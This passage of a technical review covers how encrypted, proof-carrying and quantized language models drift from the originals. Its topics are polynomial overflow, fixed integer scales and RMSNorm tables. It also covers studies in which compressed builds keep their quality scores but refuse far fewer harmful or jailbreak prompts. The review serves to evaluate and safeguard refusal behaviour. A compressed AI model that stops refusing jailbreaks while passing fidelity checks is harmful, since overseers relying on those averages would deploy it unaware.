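One polynomial substitute for softmax raises each score to a power p and divides by the sum of the results. With p = 2 and scores of 3, 2 and 1, it gives 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, close to the exact softmax values of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the exact softmax, but the substitute then gives 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28, which keeps the same top answer with much lower confidence. Negative scores can change the top answer too, because squaring removes the sign. For scores of 2, 1 and −3, the lowest score gets the largest share, 0.64.

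*CGF-Softmax* preserves the order of the options and the ratios between their probabilities, but the probabilities need not add up to 1. If its estimate of the denominator is 10% too low, a confidence of 0.80 becomes 0.89. Every option is off by the same factor, so an accuracy test would not detect the error.

None of the studies of encrypted networks described so far reports a calibration error. The 99.7% agreement that Min and colleagues found for encrypted filters concerns decisions, which can match even when the probabilities differ. Out-of-range inputs could have a larger effect. If a diverging polynomial greatly inflates one of the final scores, even an exact softmax will give that option a confidence of nearly 100%.

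### Measures that avoid the trap

The simplest safeguard is to report accuracy and average confidence next to ECE. Readers would be unlikely to mistake the ruined model's ECE of 0.01 for an improvement if they also saw its accuracy of 2%. AUROC also helps, since it falls towards 0.5 when confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

Detecting a smaller failure requires measuring calibration separately on the answers that compression changed. Suppose a build changes 50 of 1,000 answers and is 80% confident in those 50, but gets only 15 of them right. The 50-point gap between confidence and accuracy adds at most 2.5 points to the overall ECE, and may add nothing if other answers in the same bin are underconfident. The separate measurement has to cover every changed answer, including those that became right. The lost-knowledge figures of Wu and colleagues cover only answers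 that went from right to wrong, for which any confidence above zero is too high.

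## Stress tests and formal verification of encrypted networks

Engineers usually use sample data to set the ranges over which they fit polynomials, so an encrypted network is reliable only while later inputs resemble the sample. Kern and colleagues tested this on small classifiers, one of which failed on nearly half of the slightly altered images. They also built networks whose ranges provably hold for every allowed input. There is so far no comparable stress test or proof for language models.

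### Overflow events

An overflow event, as Kern and colleagues define it, happens when an allowed input pushes at least one internal value outside its fitted range. If the polynomials in layer k were fitted on the range from a_k to b_k, an input x causes an overflow event when

$$f_\pi^{(k)}(x) \notin [a_k, b_k] \quad \text{for some layer } k,$$

where f_π^(k)(x) stands for the values that enter the activation functions of that layer. A single value is enough, because its error passes into every later layer.

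The definition covers both slight excesses and the large ones that make an output unreadable. Kern and colleagues ran some of the overflowing digit images through a real CKKS program, and every one ended in an arithmetic error.

The server cannot detect an overflow, because the encrypted computation always returns a result and the server cannot compare encrypted values with their limits. Even after decryption, the user may mistake the result of a small overflow for an ordinary wrong answer.

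### How often ranges fail

Kern and colleagues used one dataset to set ranges and another of the same kind to look for overflows. They tested one classifier for credit risk (HELOC), one for handwritten digits and two for small photographs. The last two columns give the share of inputs that caused an overflow.

| Network | Ranges set on | Tested on | Unaltered inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
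| Credit risk | Half of HELOC | Other half | 0% | 0.05% |
| Digits | MNIST | USPS | 5.18% | 12.30% |
| Photographs, smaller network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0% | 0.10% |
| Photographs, larger network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0% | 46.70% |

The 5.18% figure is the most worrying because nobody had to search for those failures. Switching between MNIST and USPS, both collections of handwritten digits, was enough to push that share of images outside the ranges.

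For the last column, a program adjusted each input within set limits to push the internal values away from the middle of their ranges. It could rotate, shift and add faint noise to the digits, but only rotate and add noise to the photographs. The limits were fairly generous, allowing a digit to turn by up to 23 degrees, but the results still look like images an honest user might submit.

The 46.7% is therefore the share of images with a failure nearby, not how often users would encounter one. None of the roughly 2,000 unaltered CIFAR-10.1 images caused an overflow, which suggests a natural rate below about 0.15%. It is unclear why the larger network did so much worse than the smaller one. Its first three layers have twice as many units, but doubling the number of values that could overflow would raise a rate of 0.1% to only about 0.2%.

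These rates may also be higher than in a typical encrypted network. Kern and colleagues gave every unit its own polynomial and range, whereas most systems share them across a whole layer. Suppose the sample never drove one unit above 1 but drove another to 10. If the first unit later reaches 2, it leaves its own range but would have stayed well inside a shared one.

Engineers can make sampled ranges safer, for example by doubling them or using one very wide range throughout. Kern and colleagues argue that these remedies cannot rule out overflows, and no range can without a proof. But they did not test the remedies separately, so the table does not show how much doubling the ranges would have helped.

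### Certified ranges

The alternative is to calculate how large each internal value could ever get. For an image classifier, the allowed inputs are all images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, including images that look like nothing at all. The method works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Calculate limits that the values entering the layer cannot exceed for any allowed input.
2. Fit a polynomial to the activation function between those limits, using the Remez algorithm, and calculate its worst error ε.
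3. Treat the layer's output as the exact activation plus an unknown error between −ε and ε.
4. Use that output, error included, to calculate the limits for the next layer.
5. After the last layer, bound the difference between the final outputs of the polynomial network and the original.

A network with two units shows how the errors carry forward. The first unit computes 4x₁ − 4x₂ from two inputs between 0 and 1, so its value lies between −4 and 4. The quadratic approximation of ReLU on that range has a maximum error of 0.25. ReLU would return a value between 0 and 4, so the quadratic returns a value between −0.25 and 4.25.

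Suppose the second unit doubles this result and subtracts 3. Its value lies between −3 and 5 in the original network, but can lie between −3.5 and 5.5 in the polynomial network, so a range calculated from the original alone would be too narrow. Fitting the second quadratic on [−5.5, 5.5] adds an error of at most 5.5/16 ≈ 0.34. The second unit also doubles the first error to at most 0.5, and ReLU cannot enlarge it, so the final outputs of the two networks differ by at most 0.84.

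Earlier work used parts of this method. *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (2021) bounded the error of a whole network, but assumed that every value stayed within a large fixed range, which it checked numerically. Kern and colleagues describe two later systems that removed this assumption. LiGAR (2023) calculates the polynomial degree each part of a network needs to keep the final error below a target, but it does not produce the polynomials. ZonoPoly (2026) produces them and proves tighter error bounds. Both handle only ReLU, and neither had been shown to yield a working encrypted program.

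Kern and colleagues added support for GELU and similar smooth functions, a more powerful verifier that gives tighter error bounds, and software that turns the result into a CKKS program. On a digit classifier with ReLU, their bounds were only about 1.2 times tighter than ZonoPoly's. Using GELU reduced the error by at least a factor of a thousand on a digit classifier with polynomials of degree 100.

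### The cost of a guarantee

The certified versions of the four networks had no overflows, as the proof guarantees. Three matched the accuracy of the versions with sampled ranges to within 0.04 percentage points. The larger photograph classifier's accuracy fell from 77.28% to 75.13%.

Even that result required polynomials of degree 247. At degree 119, accuracy was 65.20% and an encrypted run took 167 seconds, compared with 191 at degree 247. The degree has to be high because the certified ranges are wide, partly to cover inputs that nobody will ever submit and partly because the calculated bounds are looser than necessary. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(−x), with x between −4 and 4. Each can reach 4, so adding their maximums gives an upper bound of 8 for their sum. But one of them is always zero, so the sum never exceeds 4. Verification programs track some of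 these relationships, but the bounds still get looser from layer to layer.

A guarantee against overflow is also weaker than a guarantee that the answer stays the same. If every output score can be off by up to B, the gap between the top two scores can shrink by 2B, so only a margin above 2B is safe. These are the bounds for three of the GELU networks:

| Network | Polynomial degree | Observed range of outputs | Proven bound B | Margin needed |
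|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, four layers of 256 units | 119 | −18.9 to 25.0 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| Photographs, smaller | 247 | −13.9 to 17.2 | 0.93 | 1.86 |
| Photographs, larger | 247 | −14.7 to 20.3 | 18.64 | 37.28 |

The bound rules out a changed answer for practically every decision the digit classifier makes. The larger photograph classifier cannot overflow, but the bound does not rule out a changed answer for even one image, because the required margin is wider than the whole range of outputs Kern and colleagues observed.

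The largest network Kern and colleagues certified, which predicts how long aircraft parts will last, has 10,300 units, while Llama 3 8B applies SiLU to 458,752 values for every token. Deeper networks would also need bootstrapping, which the method does not yet cover, and Kern and colleagues expect the bounds to become too loose for such networks. They trained their networks with a penalty on large weights to keep the ranges narrow, so the method would probably do worse on a model trained without this penalty. The proofs leave out the small random errors from encryption, which Kern and colleagues measured separately.

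### Training a network to stay in range

Instead of widening the range to fit the network, developers can train the network to fit the range. *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) adds a "range loss" to the usual training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + w\,\big\|\big(\|x^1\|_\infty, \dots, \|x^L\|_\infty\big)\big\|_q,$$

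where ‖xⁱ‖∞ is the largest input, ignoring its sign, to the activation functions in layer i. If the largest inputs in three layers are 4, 12 and 3, the penalty is their sum, 19, for q = 1, and the largest of them, 12, for q = ∞. The weight w sets how much accuracy the training may give up for narrower ranges. Once the ranges have shrunk, the developers estimate them and fit a separate polynomial to each layer.

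Other methods fix the range first and penalise values outside it. PILLAR, from *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023), does this and trains with the polynomials already in place. This is risky because an untrained network has not yet learned to keep its values small. If a degree-four polynomial outputs roughly x⁴ for large x, an input of 10 becomes about 10⁴ after one layer, 10¹⁶ after two and 10⁶⁴ after three, which is more than 32-bit arithmetic can store. The software records it as infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another gives an undefined value, so training cannot continue.

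PILLAR avoids this by clipping values to the range during training and phasing in the penalty over the first passes through the data. Without these steps, the penalty itself could become infinite.

The same problem can arise in much simpler models. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes training on census data with a polynomial fitted on [−7, 7]. Values left the range, and the polynomial diverged until the program failed. According to the paper, the true loss in logistic regression cannot be negative, but its polynomial version may fall without limit outside the range. Minimising the loss can then push values further out.

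Al Hossain and Rahman's boundary loss makes leaving the range increasingly expensive. In *A Training Framework for Optimal and Stable Training of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025), they define the penalty for a layer with n activation inputs as

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(e^{\max(|x_j|-\alpha B,\;0)}-1\right),$$

where the polynomial was fitted on [−B, B] and α sets how early the penalty begins. With B = 20 and α = 0.75, it begins at 15. An input of 16 contributes 1.7 to the sum, an input of 20 contributes 147, and an input of 25 contributes about 22,000. Such steep penalties can destabilise training, so Al Hossain and Rahman also limit the size of each update, except for the parameters of batch normalisation.

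Networks trained this way lose little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, polynomials of degree 4 and 8 matched ReLU at 91%, and degree 2 reached 89%. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, degree 8 scored 66% and ReLU 64%. Training often failed when B was too small, and accuracy fell when it was too large.

These penalties apply only to training data. The PILLAR paper says its penalty ensures that the network stays in range during inference, but PILLAR stops clipping values then, so nothing enforces the range for a new input. *PAPER* (2025), which uses a similar penalty, says more cautiously that the network "is expected to" stay in range. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) also clips only during training. An earlier method relied on batch normalisation to keep values small, but the PILLAR paper reports that values still went out of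 range during inference.

Kern and colleagues did not run their search on networks trained with a range penalty, so it is unknown how much the penalty would reduce the overflow rates. Adding the penalty to a finished chat model would also require further training, which can itself weaken refusal.

### How encrypted language models set their ranges

Encrypted language models rely on measured ranges. Fan and colleagues used a safety factor of 1.2 for Llama 3 8B, a smaller margin than the doubling some image classifiers use. They also mention checks for out-of-range values but do not describe them.

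A rough calculation shows what happens if a value gets past it. Their SiLU polynomials have an average degree of 23 and a permitted error of 0.02. Just outside the fitted range, the error of such a polynomial grows about as fast as a Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree. At 10% past the edge this gives

$$0.02 \times \cosh\big(23\,\mathrm{arccosh}(1.1)\big) \approx 270.$$

The true figure could easily be half or twice that, but even an error of 100 would probably be larger than the correct output. A value would have to be 32% larger than any in the sample to cause such an error.

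*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses two techniques to limit the largest values in an encrypted version of Llama 2, as Fan and colleagues describe. The first deals with tokens at the start of a text, which can produce far larger activations than the rest. The server puts a fixed, public prefix before every prompt and computes its effects in advance without encryption, so the extreme values arise in that computation instead of in the encrypted part.

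The second technique rotates the activations to spread a large value over many positions. For example, one rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest value. But it also turns (4, 4, 4, 4) into (8, 0, 0, 0), so the rotation could increase the largest value for an unusual input. The next weight matrix undoes the rotation before SiLU is applied, so the technique does not narrow the range over which SiLU must be approximated. It mainly helps with values that the server has to bootstrap.

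Fan and colleagues tested their ranges very lightly. They measured the polynomials' perplexity without encryption, on only 1,016 tokens. The paper still has the placeholder "XXX" in place of the encrypted model's perplexity. The only check it reports on encrypted output is three runs on one passage, each of which produced the expected next token. The model is also the base version of Llama 3, which has not been trained to refuse, so testing it on harmful requests would show little about refusal.

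### Prompts that would test the ranges

The most useful test prompts would differ from the text used to set the ranges. Fan and colleagues compared two collections of general text, which is more like comparing two halves of MNIST than comparing MNIST with USPS. Computer code, less common languages, long runs of one repeated token and the markers that separate turns in a chat would differ more from the text used to set the ranges. So would jailbreaks, especially those ending in strings of optimized symbols, although these strings do not necessarily produce extreme activations.

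In Fan and colleagues' version of softmax, the possible maximum of the first sum grows sixteenfold when a prompt lengthens from 128 tokens to 2,048, so a system with ranges measured at 128 tokens would need new measurements. The longer prompt also gives SiLU more chances to overflow, because it processes about 940 million values instead of 59 million.

Park and colleagues ran an input of 4,096 tokens, of which only the last 128 were encrypted, and Fan and colleagues cite the run for its speed. Min and colleagues appear to have published the only test of jailbreaks on an encrypted chat model. They padded their inputs to 2,048 tokens, and they don't report their fitted ranges or how many values fell outside them.

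Their results give some indirect evidence that prompts did not often cause severe overflows. If prompts had, the encrypted filters would probably have disagreed with their unencrypted versions in more than 0.3% of cases. But a corrupted value can still lead to the right decision by chance, particularly in a filter that lets most prompts through. The comparison also covers only how the models read a prompt, not the reply of up to 200 tokens that followed. Their degree-127 polynomial for SiLU can cover a much wider range than one of degree 23 at the same accuracy.

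A direct test would not need encryption. Fan and colleagues already run their polynomials on unencrypted text to measure perplexity. The same could be done with a chat model and a set of jailbreak prompts. Recording the largest input to each polynomial would show which prompts produce inputs outside the fitted ranges, and by how much.

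## Integer scaling for cryptographic proofs of inference

Encryption hides a prompt from the server, but it does not show which model the server ran. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses proofs of inference to catch providers that secretly replace or quantize the model they advertise. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights, and sends each output with a certificate that the committed model produced it. If the certificate is a zero-knowledge proof, anyone can check it without seeing the weights.

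These proofs work in a finite field, the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a large prime p, with results wrapping around at p. Floating-point numbers, the usual format in neural networks, have no direct equivalent there (*ZKTorch*, 2025). A proof can imitate them, but this makes proving much slower. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) estimated that proving the main weighted sums in one of the 48 blocks of Qwen2.5-14B would take 34 hours per token in floating point. With 16-bit integers it took 95 seconds. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), most systems avoid floating point for this reason. Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025) regard the resulting loss of precision as a weakness and built a more precise system, ZIP.

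### One multiplication

Suppose the scale is 2⁸ = 256 and the network has to multiply a weight of 0.70 by an activation of 1.30.

1. Multiply both numbers by 256 and round them, which gives 179 and 333.
2. Multiply the integers: 179 × 333 = 59,607. The product has a scale of 256², so it stands for 59,607/65,536 ≈ 0.910.
3. Divide by 256 to return to the original scale. The quotient is 232, which stands for 0.906, and the remainder is 215.

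The third step, rescaling, keeps the numbers small enough for the field. Without it, the number 1 would become 2³² after three successive multiplications, too large for the 31-bit primes used in many fast proof systems. *Bionetta* (2025), a report on a proof system for image networks, describes an earlier tool that never solved this problem, so with 30 layers its scale could be no larger than about 340.

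A field has no operation for division with rounding, so the prover does the division separately and then proves that

$$59{,}607 = 256 \times 232 + 215.$$

A cheating prover could satisfy the equation with a quotient of 500 and a remainder of −68,393, so the proof includes a range check that the remainder lies between 0 and 255. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) explains that without such checks, values that have wrapped around the prime can satisfy the same equations as the correct ones.

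A range check can use a lookup table. The prover shows that the remainder appears in a public list of the numbers from 0 to 255, without revealing its value. Activation functions use the same method, with a table of input-output pairs. Polynomials are less convenient here than under CKKS, because each multiplication raises the scale and requires more rescaling.

### Ranges fixed before the prompt arrives

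The scales and tables are part of the statement the provider proves, so engineers fix them before they know the input. An ordinary 8-bit build can choose a new scale for each prompt, but doing so inside a proof adds a lot of work.

The data used to set the ranges therefore determine which values the model can represent. Yoon and colleagues used eight 512-token passages from WikiText-2, about 4,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in total. They recorded the largest activation at each point in the network and set the scales to match. The same scales would apply to a jailbreak prompt. Any activation above the recorded maximum saturates, and an input beyond the end of a table gets the last entry.

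Some designs may omit this clipping. An out-of-range input then has no entry in the table, so even an honest provider cannot produce a valid proof. This failure is visible, unlike an overflow in an encrypted network. With clipping, the proof succeeds and certifies the saturated value.

### Precision in nine language models

Yoon and colleagues tested nine models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3-30B-A3B, and varied the precision of weights, activations and tables separately. They simulated the integer arithmetic in ordinary software, because full proofs for the largest models need too much memory. On GPT-2 Small, the simulated weighted sums differed from true integer results by less than 0.3%.

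Activations needed more precision than weights. Reducing the weights to 8 bits while keeping 16-bit activations raised perplexity by at most about 20%, but reducing the activations to 8 bits while keeping 16-bit weights made it more than ten times as high in most models. Most models needed 12- or 14-bit activations to come close to the original perplexity.

Fixed scales probably cause much of this loss. With fixed scales and 12-bit weights and activations, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 17.30 on C4, against 9.12 for the original. Choosing a new activation scale for each token reduced it to 9.13. These dynamic scales did better than fixed ones in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, but they were also finer, since each covers one token and a fixed scale covers all of them. At 16 bits the choice hardly mattered, and every version stayed within about 1.2% of the original's perplexity.

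The fixed scales in these tests came from the largest value observed. Yoon and colleagues' software can instead use a percentile, which would clip a few extreme values and represent the rest more finely. They report no results for percentiles, so which choice works better is unknown.

Low precision also saves almost no proving time. A proof for GPT-2 Small took 104 seconds with 16-bit activations and 106 seconds with 8-bit activations, because the number of operations stays about the same. Designers therefore have little reason to go below 16 bits, whereas in ordinary quantization every bit removed saves memory. Above 16 bits, products can overflow a 31-bit field, and proving time rises sharply.

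### The weak point in RMSNorm

The worst failures came from one table. RMSNorm, the step that keeps activations at a steady size in most recent language models, divides each value by the root mean square of its group:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where d is the number of values and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Learned weights then rescale the results.) The proof looks up the inverse square root in a table. The figures below show how many times higher perplexity on WikiText-2 became when Yoon and colleagues added tables to a model with 16-bit weights and activations.

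| Model | All tables 16-bit | Only the RMSNorm table, 16-bit | RMSNorm table 24-bit, others 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,127 | 1,127 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,497 | 1,528 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5 | 32.6 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 131 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

At one point in the Qwen2.5-7B network, the data used to set the table's range produced mean squares as high as 65,461. A 16-bit table has 65,536 evenly spaced entries, so neighbouring entries were almost 1 apart, and 66% of the inputs rounded to zero. RMSNorm should multiply by 2 when the mean square is 0.25, but if that value is rounded to zero and ε is one millionth, it would multiply by 1,000.

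Every value stayed within the table's range, but the range was so wide that the table could not distinguish ordinary values. Polynomial approximations have a similar trade-off between width and accuracy. A 24-bit table reduced the spacing to 0.004 and solved the problem. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the RMSNorm table did little harm by itself but ruined the model when combined with the other tables, so testing each table separately would have missed the fault.

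A 24-bit table has 16.8 million entries, so Yoon and colleagues raise the precision only for RMSNorm. In GPT-2 Small, using 24-bit tables for GELU and the exponential in softmax increased proving time from 103 to 266 seconds.

### Fidelity as an average

Yoon and colleagues define the fidelity error of a quantized model M_Q as

$$\delta_d(M, Q; D) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[d(M(x), M_Q(x))\big].$$

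Here M is the original model, Q is the quantization scheme, D is a distribution of prompts, and d is any measure of how much two outputs differ. A scheme is acceptable if this average is below a chosen threshold.

A low average can hide a serious failure on rare prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and d is the KL divergence for the choice between refusing and complying. On ordinary prompts the divergence is 0.004. On jailbreaks the chance of refusal falls from 99% to 5%, a divergence of about 2.9. The fidelity error is

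$$0.999 \times 0.004 + 0.001 \times 2.9 \approx 0.007,$$

so the build passes a threshold of 0.01 even though it has stopped refusing jailbreaks. If D contained only jailbreaks, the error would be 2.9. The definition allows either choice, but Yoon and colleagues measured divergence on WikiText-2 and C4, where jailbreaks are practically absent.

On that text, the repaired 16-bit builds stayed close to their originals. The 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B had a divergence of 0.004, and 96% of its five most likely next tokens matched the original's. With 12-bit weights and activations, the divergence rose to 0.55 and the match fell to 65%. The 16-bit builds also kept their accuracy on ARC-Easy and MMLU, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

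### Proving whether a text was in the training data

Yoon and colleagues also tried using these proofs to show whether a model's training data probably included a given text. The test, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the tokens that the model found least likely. A high average suggests that the model was trained on the text. The proof reveals only whether the score passes a threshold. It took about 3 seconds for a text of 4,096 tokens, compared with 91 seconds for a floating-point version. It covers only the score, so other systems would have to prove the model's own computation.

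Yoon and colleagues report that about 98% of the integer model's least likely tokens were also among the original model's least likely, and they offer this as evidence that the two would give the same verdicts. They did not compare the verdicts themselves. The integer format could also bias the score, which averages the log-probabilities of these unlikely tokens. The format stores probabilities as multiples of 1/65,536 and allows nothing smaller than 1/65,536, so no log-probability can fall below −11.1. A token with a probability of one in 100 million should contribute −18.4, and raising that to −11.1 makes an unfamiliar text look more like training data.

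### Operating ranges in NanoZK and Bionetta

*NanoZK* gives each function a fixed operating range: −8 to 0 for the exponential in softmax, −6 to 6 for GELU, and up to 64 for the mean square in RMSNorm. Wang found that perplexity changed by less than 0.01%, but the complete models in the detailed results are all GPT-2 Medium or smaller. The limit of 64 would be far too low for Qwen2.5-7B, which has a mean square of 65,461. If the table clipped that value to 64, the normalised values would be 32 times too large.

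Wang's softmax range relies on prompts being short. Any score more than 8 below the largest is clipped to exactly 8 below, so its exponential is 0.000335 instead of nearly zero. If one token should receive all the attention and the rest score far below it, the rest would wrongly receive 4% in a prompt of 128 tokens, the length in Wang's perplexity tests. With 2,000 tokens, they would receive 40%. Yoon and colleagues use a range of −20 to 0, which makes this error negligible.

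For GELU, Wang measured fewer than one out-of-range input in ten million. At that rate, a model that applies its activation function as often as Llama 3 8B could still have one about every 22 tokens.

*Bionetta* avoids fitted ranges by using only ReLU and similar functions. The proof splits each integer into bits and reads the sign from the top bit, so ReLU is exact for any integer that fits in the field. Dropping the lowest bits then rescales the number with no extra work. With a 254-bit field and a scale of 2⁸⁰, the product of two numbers can reach about 10²⁸ before it wraps around. This is much more robust than using fitted ranges, but it does not carry over directly to language models, which rely on softmax and RMSNorm.

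### What a valid proof certifies

Wang calculates that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a cheating provider could pass *NanoZK*'s full check for a 32-layer model with a probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. The guarantee applies to the integer model, with its particular scales and tables, so if that model fulfils a harmful request that the original would refuse, the proof of the harmful reply is still valid. An auditor can save time by checking only some layers, but a provider who knew which layers would be checked could alter the others undetected.

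*Certified but Private* acknowledges the same limit for a different kind of proof, which certifies that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. Its proofs cover the quantized calculation, not the floating-point model. In tests, the quantized bounds differed from the exact ones by up to 6.3% at 14 bits and by 12.6% in one small network at 8 bits. Still, every claim that held in the exact calculation also passed in the quantized one.

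Nobody appears to have published a refusal test of a language model built for cryptographic proofs of inference. The margin theory suggests that a repaired 16-bit build would change few refusals on prompts that stay within its ranges, and that a 12-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B would change many more. Researchers could test this in Yoon and colleagues' simulation without generating any proofs. A provider could then commit to the tested build, and each proof would show that a reply came from it.

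## How well fidelity checks predict safety behaviour

Yoon and colleagues judged their integer models by perplexity, divergence and two multiple-choice tests, and most people who approximate a model use similar checks. If these checks also predicted refusal, nobody would need a separate safety test. But a build that has stopped refusing may pass a check, and a build that still refuses may fail it. The first error is more dangerous, and several studies have found examples of it.

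### Accuracy, perplexity and divergence

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* compared Llama-2 and Yi chat models with quantized copies on seven standard tests. The copies' accuracy generally stayed within 2 percentage points of the originals'. But under five of the six quantization schemes, many answers, up to 13.6%, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That figure excludes changes from one wrong option to another, which would raise it.

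Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel out, even though a changed wrong answer can land on another wrong option. Dutta and colleagues explain that models are less sure of their wrong answers, so compression changes a larger share of them. In Llama-2-70B, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. For a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, those rates mean 30 changed right answers and about 53 changed wrong ones. If 21 of those 53 became right, accuracy would fall by only 0.9 percentage points, although 51 answers had moved between right and wrong.

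This balance need not hold for refusals, since a model that already refuses almost every harmful request can hardly refuse more.

Perplexity can also stay the same when a model's predictions change, because it depends only on the average log-probability. If compression moves one token's log-probability from −1 to −1.5 and another's from −3 to −2.5, the average does not change. Dutta and colleagues describe compression as adding symmetric noise of this kind, but only as an analogy. In practice the changes do not cancel completely, because random noise in a model's scores lowers the log-probability of the correct token on average.

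Changes in opposite directions do not cancel out in KL divergence, because any shift in probability increases it. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, its rank correlation with the share of changed answers was 0.981. It is therefore a better check than accuracy or perplexity, but it does not show the direction of a change, so a build that refuses more can have the same divergence as one that refuses less. It also depends on the text used to measure it. Khan and T cite a study in which high divergence tended to occur where the next token was uncertain. In ordinary text, many of those choices have nothing to do with refusal.

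The loss of likelihood on ordinary replies has a similar weakness. When Kaya halved the rounding error, most of that loss disappeared, but about half of the shift in compliance remained.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Akcora and Leung, 2026) proposes another simple measure, the overlap between the questions the original model answers correctly and those the build answers correctly. It reports that behaviour diverged at moderate levels of quantization even when accuracy looked preserved.

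### Which inputs suffer most

A fidelity check would be more useful if it included the inputs that approximation disturbs most. Chang and colleagues looked for ways to identify these inputs in advance, using 10,000 web documents and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Roughly two thirds of the documents in the worst-affected tenth under one 3- or 4-bit method were also in the worst-affected tenth under another, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

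Quantization did more damage on documents where the original model's activations in its last layers were smaller, with average correlations from −0.66 to −0.80 for 3-bit builds. RMSNorm explains this result, even though large activations usually magnify rounding errors. It rescales activations before they reach the next weights. The values (1, 1, 1, 1) stay as they are, but (1, 1, 1, 9) become about (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 2.0), and the learned scaling that follows often shrinks the extreme value as well. Without an extreme value, the ordinary values remain larger and magnify the errors in the weights they multiply.

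Rounding the weights of Llama-3-70B to 3 bits with AWQ lowered its log-probabilities less on unusual text than on ordinary text. The average drop per token was 0.14 on the documents that the original model predicted worst and 0.67 on those it predicted best. When a model already predicts a text badly, its log-probability has less room to fall. Weight rounding therefore doesn't necessarily do the most damage on a jailbreak full of strange symbols, although polynomials and fixed scales may still fail badly on such inputs.

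Chang and colleagues measured likelihood rather than refusal. But an engineer could measure these activations on harmful prompts using only the original model, then check whether the prompts with the smallest values are the ones whose refusals change after approximation.

### Quality scores and refusal in 51 builds

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Sahil Kadadekar tested whether a model that keeps its quality after quantization also keeps its safety. The study covers six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and format. Forty are llama.cpp files, from 16 bits down to about 2, and the other 11 are 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds.

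Each combination received about 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. The quality scores measured how close a reply was to a reference answer in meaning (BERTScore) or wording (ROUGE-L), and how coherent the reply was. The safety prompts covered refusal, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while its quality fell by no more than 2. Nine builds met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it because its quality fell by slightly more than 2 points. The table shows changes in percentage points.

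| Model | Format | BERTScore | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S, about 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K, about 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |
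| Mistral-7B (just missed) | Q2_K, about 2 bits | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the nine are among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. A team that tested safety only if quality had dropped would have approved all nine. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and safety, so the quality check would have caught them.

Some of these numbers look doubtful. Rounding a small model to 4 bits should not improve its answers, yet BERTScore rose by more than 8 points. A change in length or style can bring a reply closer to the reference answer without making the model more capable. The results therefore show that these scores predict refusal poorly, but another quality measure might have revealed the damage.

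The refusal rates in the table also seem to come from phrase matching, and the changes are smaller when measured by the model judge's labels. By those labels, refusal rates changed by at most 51.4 points in the GPTQ builds and 8.2 points in the Q3_K_S builds. The Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B would then not count as a hidden danger, although Kadadekar reports that relabelling the replies with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, changed none of the ten classifications. For one build of Mistral-7B, phrase matching and the judge differed by 65 points. *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) describes the same problem in models with compressed attention caches, where refusals are worded more softly and keyword counts fall while classifier labels stay stable.

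Even so, the judge found changes of more than 50 points, which phrase matching cannot explain. Rounding may not be the only cause. AWQ and GPTQ make different rounding errors, yet within each Llama and Mistral model they reduced refusal by similar amounts. By the judge's measure, the 4-bit llama.cpp format, Q4_K_M, never changed refusal by more than 2.7 points. Kadadekar ran the llama.cpp files through Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds through other software. If these programs handled the chat format differently, that alone could have weakened refusal. Running the original models through the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ builds would help separate the effect of the software from that of rounding.

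For each model, Kadadekar also calculated the correlation across builds between a quality measure and a safety measure, for 36 such pairs. Every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. For example, higher BERTScores went with more refusals in three models and fewer in the other three.

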